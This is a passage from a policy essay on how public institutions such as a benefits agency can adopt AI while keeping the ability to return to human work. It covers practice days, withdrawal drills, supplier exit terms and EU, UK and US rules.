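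These are mostly arguments for making rules early, which doesn't require using AI early. Parliament could decide now which benefit decisions a person has to make, before any agency depends on the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse do recommend some early use, partly because officials may otherwise lack the best AI advice, or the habit of using it, at a critical moment. They want governments to start training staff and remove unnecessary obstacles in procurement and data rules. A few hundred trained officials would be enough to start with, and the agency could train them without giving up any assessors.

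In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) worry that slow governments will miss AI's benefits and suffer its harms. They compare AI to the Black Death, an example they take from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The plague left Europe short of workers. Lords in Eastern Europe held wages down and serfdom grew stronger, while in the West workers gained power and feudalism weakened. Nagar and Eaves think AI could also turn small differences between institutions into large ones, because it develops much faster than the law.

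When a government does nothing about a new problem, its old laws still apply and become its policy by default. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study which found that American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations.

The plague example supports speed less than it first appears to, because the Eastern lords responded too, and their response did the damage. Most of what Nagar and Eaves recommend is about learning. They want governments to follow the latest research, collect data on how people use AI and plan for several possible futures. Some could set up in-house laboratories, as France has done. An agency could do all of this before using AI to decide any claims, and would then be better able to judge what suppliers told it.

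### Reasons to delay

Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to wait. In Tewari's model, an organisation that installs AI now gets only part of the benefit of later improvements, because it has built its software and procedures around the older system. Suppose today's system is worth 10 a year to an agency, and next year's will be worth 15. If the agency installs today's system and gets a fifth of the improvement, it receives 10 in the first year and 11 in each of the next nine, or 109 over ten years. If it waits, it receives nothing in the first year and 15 in each of the next nine, or 135.

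If the agency could capture four-fifths of the improvement, adopting now would be worth 136, slightly more than waiting. So software that is easy to upgrade makes early adoption more attractive. Slower progress also favours it. If next year's system were worth only 11, adopting now would be better even if the agency could never upgrade. The same argument for waiting may apply again next year, and an agency that always followed it would never adopt AI.

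An institution may also adopt too much AI because other people bear part of the loss. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models adopters who care less than society does about preserving human ability. If using AI reduces that ability, they choose more AI than is best for society. For example, the agency might save 5 million by training fewer assessors, then lose 3 million later because it has less skill to draw on. If neighbouring agencies that would have recruited some of those assessors lose another 4 million, the agency still gains 2 million, but the country as a whole loses 2 million.

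That result follows almost directly from the assumption that adopters undervalue human skill, and the model doesn't show how much real institutions undervalue it. The model does give a ministry a reason to look beyond each agency's own business case. An agency has less reason to delay adoption if neighbouring agencies have already stopped hiring trained assessors.

### What decides between them

An agency may have good reasons to adopt AI early in one office and wait in another. Its security team faces opponents whose tools are improving, and can run an AI system alongside its analysts while they keep their skills. Its claims department has no such opponent, a mistake could leave someone without money for rent, and going back to human assessment becomes harder with every assessor who retires. The security team should probably start now, while the claims department should begin with a small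 pilot.

The claims department has less time to decide if it is already failing. With only 300 assessors, it could settle 7,500 of its 12,000 weekly claims, and the backlog would grow by 4,500 a week. Waiting a year for better evidence would do serious harm, even if giving up AI later were expensive. Hiring might still be better than adopting AI, but only if the agency could find and train people quickly enough.

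Whether an institution can learn from others matters as much. A court with unusual cases may have to test AI itself, whereas one of 20 similar benefits agencies can wait for another's results, provided that agency publishes its failures as well as its successes. But each agency would rather let another take the risk, and if they all wait, there will be no results to learn from. The ministry may therefore have to pay one to go first.

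## Measures that keep a return possible

An institution that has adopted AI can still limit the cost of going back, but it has to spend the money while the system is working well, when the spending looks most wasteful. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies that cut staff may maintain their output but lose their ability to recover from a failure. The right measure depends on what makes a return expensive. A second supplier can help an agency whose archive only one supplier can read, but an agency whose assessors can no longer decide claims themselves needs to train them.

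### Specialists and practice days

The benefits agency could keep some assessors who never use AI. An assessor decides 25 claims a week by hand, or checks 100 AI drafts. If 40 specialists decided 1,000 claims a week by hand, the agency would need another 110 assessors to check drafts of the other 11,000. It would employ 150 assessors instead of 120, and the 30 extra posts would be about 8 per cent of the 360 that AI had made unnecessary.

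The specialists would be most useful as teachers, because Lambiotte's model suggests that the speed of relearning decides whether a return is possible. They should receive a random selection of claims, so that they stay familiar with difficult ones. The agency would also have to keep people who can settle disagreements between assessors. In an example from Gan and Gan, submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose by 60 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The list of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help to decide, grew by only 32 per cent. An agency that counted only its assessors could overlook a similar shortage of senior staff.

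Alternatively, every assessor could work without AI one day a week. Each would then settle 85 claims a week instead of 100, and the agency would need 142 assessors. The 22 extra posts would use up about 6 per cent of the saving.

Park and colleagues simulated practice rules of this kind for an AI system at 90 per cent of expert ability.

| Share of tasks done without AI | Remaining human capability (1 = full) |
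|---|---|
| No rule | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that working one day in five without AI preserves 92 per cent more capability than having no rule. But people in the simulation still lose more than two-thirds of their skill, and it takes two days in five to keep them above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient. At two days a week, the agency would need 172 assessors, 52 more than it has. The skill figures come from a model that predicts a collapse nobody has observed, so they are a poor basis for choosing the number of days.

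Rules that require workers to practise their skills exist mainly in aviation and nuclear power. US reactor operators must work the minimum number of shifts described earlier and pass an operating test every year. Gan and Gan suggest that institutions using AI similarly require a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without AI, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They also point out that no existing evidence shows how much a change in practice affects people's later ability to find errors unaided. The nuclear rules show that an industry can operate under such requirements, but not how well the requirements preserve skill.

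Assessors can practise on old claims instead of live ones. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has worked better than traditional clinical training for some specific skills. The agency could have assessors decide old claims without seeing the AI's draft, then compare their decisions with the results of appeals. This wouldn't delay anyone's payment, though old claims may not include the newest kinds of fraud.

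### Why institutions keep too little skill

Even a well-run institution may let human skill decline because its AI is good. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors and chooses how much human practice to pay for. The organisation bears the full harm from missed errors and minimises its total expected costs.

| Quality of the checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
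|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The better the checker, the less human skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice, and with the best checker it pays for none. This minimises expected costs if the checker rarely fails, but the organisation then misses nearly four-fifths of errors at the start of a failure. These results are simulated, and the recovery within ten periods depends on how quickly training works.

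A regulator could require the organisation to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the model, this adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the best one, but total costs with the best checker are still well below those with the others. The rule matters more when other people bear the harm from mistakes. Without the rule, if an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30 per cent of the harm, it catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker fails, instead of 50 per cent. A benefits agency could easily be in this position, because a claimant who wrongly loses an allowance bears most of the harm.

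### Switching the AI off on purpose

Practice keeps individuals skilled, but it doesn't show whether the whole agency could cope without AI. To find out, the agency needs a withdrawal drill, in which it switches off the AI and tries to carry on. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control" and calls it fictional. Shelby's test is whether the institution has staffed the fallback, kept the necessary skills and used it often enough.

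The agency can afford a one-day drill. Its 120 assessors would settle 600 claims by hand instead of 2,400. Checking drafts of the remaining 1,800 afterwards would take 720 hours, or six hours of overtime per assessor. A longer drill would cost more, but it would also reveal more because people can get through a single day on extra effort.

British financial regulators already require something similar. Banks must identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. These rules cover services that use AI, but Shelby suspects that many firms leave AI out of their plans. The suspicion is reasonable, but he infers it from how firms divide responsibility between departments and has not measured it.

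An ordinary outage drill also misses failures in which a model keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. Shelby therefore wants firms to set limits for accuracy as well as downtime, and to test the model regularly on cases with known answers. The agency could, for example, decide to switch to its fallback if the system gets more than 5 of 100 test claims wrong.

Real outages give some idea of what a fallback can do. In May 2021 criminals attacked Ireland's health service with ransomware, and it shut down its IT systems. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and restoring nearly all the systems took about four months. Emergency care continued partly because the computers had only stored and moved information, and doctors and nurses still knew how to diagnose and treat patients. The case shows what paper can replace, but it doesn't show what would happen in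 a hospital that had also handed its diagnoses to AI, which would probably have coped much less well.

Drills can become a formality if the director announces the date in advance, because managers can then bring in extra staff, choose easy claims and report a success. An auditor could prevent some of this by choosing the date, planting errors among the claims and publishing the results. The agency should also block access to AI during the drill, since some participants in Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs used it despite being told not to.

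Planted errors are useful, but a small test measures skill only roughly. With 100 faulty claims and 100 sound ones, the agency could tell staff who catch half of all errors from staff who catch 90 per cent, but it couldn't reliably detect a modest decline over one year. Gan and Gan recommend larger tests, longer intervals or combined results from many people. The test also needs sound claims, because someone who rejected every claim would catch all the errors.

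*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests comparing performance with and without AI over time. If assisted output rises while unaided performance falls, an agency is losing its ability to work without AI even though it looks more productive. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that armed forces report unaided performance as a measure of readiness, alongside the condition of their equipment.

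### Returning to the work

Switching off an AI system doesn't bring back the skill it replaced. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect human skills to return on their own, then find that they lack skilled staff, unwritten knowledge and confidence in their own decisions. An institution therefore needs a training plan for the people who will take the task back.

If the agency's 110 assessors who use AI each needed 40 hours of supervised work, as US reactor operators do after missing too many shifts, its 40 specialists could supervise them in about a week, taking two or three assessors each. But the specialists would have little time for their own claims, so most of the 1,000 they normally settle in a week would go unsettled. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* likewise points out that in an emergency, the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere.

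Staff who start training only after a failure can't help in the first weeks. Gan and Gan give the example of an organisation that loses 10 per cent of its checking ability each period and can't replace it until the fourth period after a failure. It must start with 37 per cent more checking ability than the minimum it needs, since 1.37 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 1. It would need less if doing the work by hand kept people's skills up, or if some trainees were already close to finishing.

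### Making it possible to leave a supplier

The agency can depend less on a supplier by keeping its own copy of everything it would need to switch to another. This includes the annotated archive in a format that other products can read, its 300 prompts and workflows, and a set of old claims for testing new models. Shelby also recommends an interface between the agency's software and the model, so that programmers can replace the model without rewriting every connection.

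A second model is more useful if the agency has already certified it and keeps it up to date. If the agency changes 30 workflows each quarter and adapting each one for the second model takes half a day, the work takes 60 working days a year, about a quarter of a programmer's time, on top of certification and regular tests. The agency then avoids most of the delay that the Pentagon faced when it removed Claude.

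The contract should also give the agency time to leave. In the earlier example, the supplier gave 11 weeks' notice but a replacement needed 26, so an exit clause would need to oblige the supplier to continue the service for at least 26 weeks after giving notice. The supplier may charge more for this, and the clause would not protect the agency if the supplier goes bankrupt or a government orders an immediate stop.

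EU law gives financial firms the most detailed duties of this kind. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must test their exit plans and identify alternatives, such as switching to another provider or bringing the service in-house. A bank could meet these requirements by running a model on its own computers, even if its staff could not do the work without AI.

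The EU's Data Act covers cloud services more generally and has applied since September 2025. As adopted in 2023, it limits the notice period for switching providers to two months, normally allows 30 days for the move and abolishes switching charges from January 2027. If the agency uses AI through a cloud service, the Act could help it move its archive, but the agency would still have to test whether its prompts work with the new model.

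The US Office of Management and Budget sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its 2025 memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) tells them to pay attention to data portability and long-term interoperability when they buy AI. According to a summary on JD Supra, the memo recommends contract terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge, licensing and clear pricing. Such terms are easy to request before a purchase but much harder to obtain afterwards, when the supplier knows that the agency would struggle to leave.

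Later federal policies add to M-25-22. *OMB Issues New Policy On Federal IT Transparency And Acquisition Oversight* (Mitchell Baker, 2026) describes a March 2026 memo that tells agencies to require suppliers to disclose prices and usage so that other agencies can see them, which could make offers easier to compare. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes a December 2025 memo whose political neutrality terms support ending a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. This gives an agency another reason to leave a supplier, but the agency would still need to find a replacement.

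The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has also issued contract language for AI. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) says the language takes effect on 19 October 2026 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice. It is too early to know whether any of these policies has made it easier to change supplier.

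### Few rules protect the ability to work without AI

The EU's AI Act comes closer to protecting human ability because it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. Institutions that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

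*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* argues that such rules require a human to be present but don't set conditions for that person's competence. This is slightly too harsh, since the AI Act does require competence. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how people should maintain that competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they would still have it if the AI were unavailable. An assessor could understand the system well enough to supervise it and still be unable to decide 25 claims a week without it.

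Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending law delaying them came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. A benefits agency's system probably belongs in this group. The date for AI in products such as machinery is 2 August 2028. The amendment also clarifies a grace period for some systems already in use, so some agencies may have longer.

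| Rules | Who they cover | What they mainly protect |
|---|---|---|
| DORA exit strategies | EU financial firms | Ability to leave a supplier |
| Data Act switching rights | Customers of cloud services in the EU | Ability to leave a supplier |
| OMB M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Ability to leave a supplier |
| UK operational resilience rules | British financial firms | Continuity of important services |
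| AI Act human oversight | Developers and users of high-risk AI in the EU | Supervision while the AI is running |
| US reactor and pilot rules | Reactor operators and airline pilots | Recent practice and tested skill |

Only the rules in the last row directly require people to keep and demonstrate a practical skill, and lawmakers wrote those rules for older kinds of automation. The British rules may lead a bank to keep staff who can do the work by hand, but a second automated system could also satisfy the rules. None of the rules in the table requires a benefits agency to show that its staff could decide claims without AI.

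A government could require each institution to name the tasks that must continue during a failure and prove it can do them, without prescribing a number of practice days. An institution that can safely delay a decision, or has a different kind of check that works well enough, may need few or no people in reserve. Forcing it to keep manual skills anyway would waste money that could pay for more useful protection.

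### Keeping human authority

The agency's staff may know how to decide claims but lack the authority to do so. Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions, such as those in democratic government, armed forces and critical infrastructure. The minimum would apply to decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement settles a matter.

If an appeals committee has three people and two AI members that vote alike, the AI members decide every case in which the people disagree. A rule that every decision needs at least two human votes would prevent this. If the AI members sided with a lone dissenter, neither side would have a valid majority, and the case would go to a new committee. Suppose the people disagree in 200 of 1,000 appeals, and the AI members side with the dissenter in half of those. The agency would then need 100 extra hearings, or 10 per cent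 more. The rule would not stop two people from approving the AI's proposal without reading the file.

Parliament could also put an expiry date on any power it delegates to AI. Supporters would then need a majority to continue the delegation, whereas at present the agency bound by the one-day rule keeps using automated decisions until a majority votes to stop it. The main drawback is the parliamentary time that renewals would take, though a supplier may also charge more for a system that might become illegal in four years.

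Expiry dates have a mixed record. The British Parliament has to renew the law that governs the armed forces at least every five years, and it does so routinely because the country could hardly do without military discipline. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 lapsed after two years as planned, when the country could manage without them. If the benefits agency has only 120 assessors when its permission to use AI runs out, members of parliament will renew the permission whatever they think of the system. An expiry date is therefore much more useful if the agency must publish the results of a withdrawal drill before the vote.

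Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they began losing it to AI faster than expected. Restoring it would require expertise, institutional knowledge and the procedures through which people deliberate. They set no standard for how much of each an organisation should preserve, and no institution seems to have published the results of such an assessment.

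### When people are too slow

A harder objection is that the remaining staff can't take over all of the system's work. Even with 142 well-practised assessors, the agency could decide only 3,550 of its 12,000 weekly claims by hand. Keeping all 480 original assessors would solve this, but then AI would save almost nothing.

The fallback can be limited to urgent work, however. Suppose 3,400 of the weekly claims come from people who may be unable to pay for food or rent while they wait, and the other 8,600 are renewals. The agency could extend the renewal payments for six months without a decision, and the 142 assessors could then handle every urgent claim.

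Extending renewals costs money because some people will be paid after their entitlement ends. If the failure lasted 26 weeks, the agency would extend 223,600 payments. If 2 per cent of those people were no longer entitled and each received 100 a week for the six months, the agency would lose about 12 million. It would also have to carry out a large number of postponed reviews afterwards. Parliament might accept this, but it should decide before the emergency, since the agency may have no legal power to pay without an assessment.

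Gan and Gan describe a similar choice in checking for errors. In their model, when the automated checker fails, the organisation with the best checker catches 21.5 per cent of errors if it allows a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 50.6 per cent with the same staff if it allows 20 per cent. The higher rate makes more innocent people wait while someone investigates, so it works better for payments that can wait a week than for someone's rent.

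Some tasks have no useful manual fallback. People can't compare 624,000 claims for repeated phrases, or respond to every automated attack on a network within minutes. For these tasks, the agency needs another automated system that fails for different reasons, such as a simple program with fixed rules. One of Shelby's examples is a bank that replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The bank has a cruder system to fall back on if it keeps the old rules up to date, but it may have none if it deletes them.

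### A reversibility test for the benefits agency

The agency could test its ability to return in one office that receives a tenth of its claims, including 340 urgent ones a week. An outside auditor would choose the test date and which errors to plant. The pass marks in the table are examples, and the agency would set its own in advance.

| What the auditor tests | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding urgent claims by hand | Staff decide all 340 a week for four weeks | A backlog of urgent claims grows |
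| Finding mistakes unaided | Staff catch at least 80 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flag at most 10 of 100 sound claims | Staff miss either target |
| Returning after long AI use | Assessors who have used AI for a year meet the same standard after 40 supervised hours | They need longer, or nobody is free to supervise them |
| Changing supplier | An approved second model processes 1,000 old claims from the agency's own archive within two weeks | The move needs the first supplier's help or a new approval |
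| Using legal authority | A named official switches off the AI within a day, and staff may lawfully decide claims | The return needs a new law, or no one will give the order |

If the agency has made no preparations, the office has 12 assessors, who can decide at most 300 urgent claims a week, and it fails. With one practice day a week, it would have 14. That would be enough if they still worked as quickly as before the agency adopted AI, because they could decide 350 claims a week. If they had slowed to 20 claims each, they could decide only 280, and the office would still fail.

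Four weeks can't show whether staff could keep going for the 26 weeks that a new supplier might need. If exhaustion and resignations reduced the office's capacity by 1 per cent a week, it would need 18 assessors at the start to handle all the urgent claims for the full 26 weeks. Across the agency that would be about 175 assessors, or 55 more than it has now.

An approved second model would reduce this number, because staff would have to work without a model for only two weeks. But if the agency had switched off the first model because of a serious error, it would have to check whether the second makes the same error, which could take much longer. The agency should therefore base its staffing on how long it would take to get a replacement it trusts.

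An agency that fails the test can still have good reasons to keep using AI. It could hire more assessors and retake the test, or parliament could accept the dependence, as hospitals accept their dependence on electricity. If parliament does that, the agency should stop describing its remaining assessors as a fallback.
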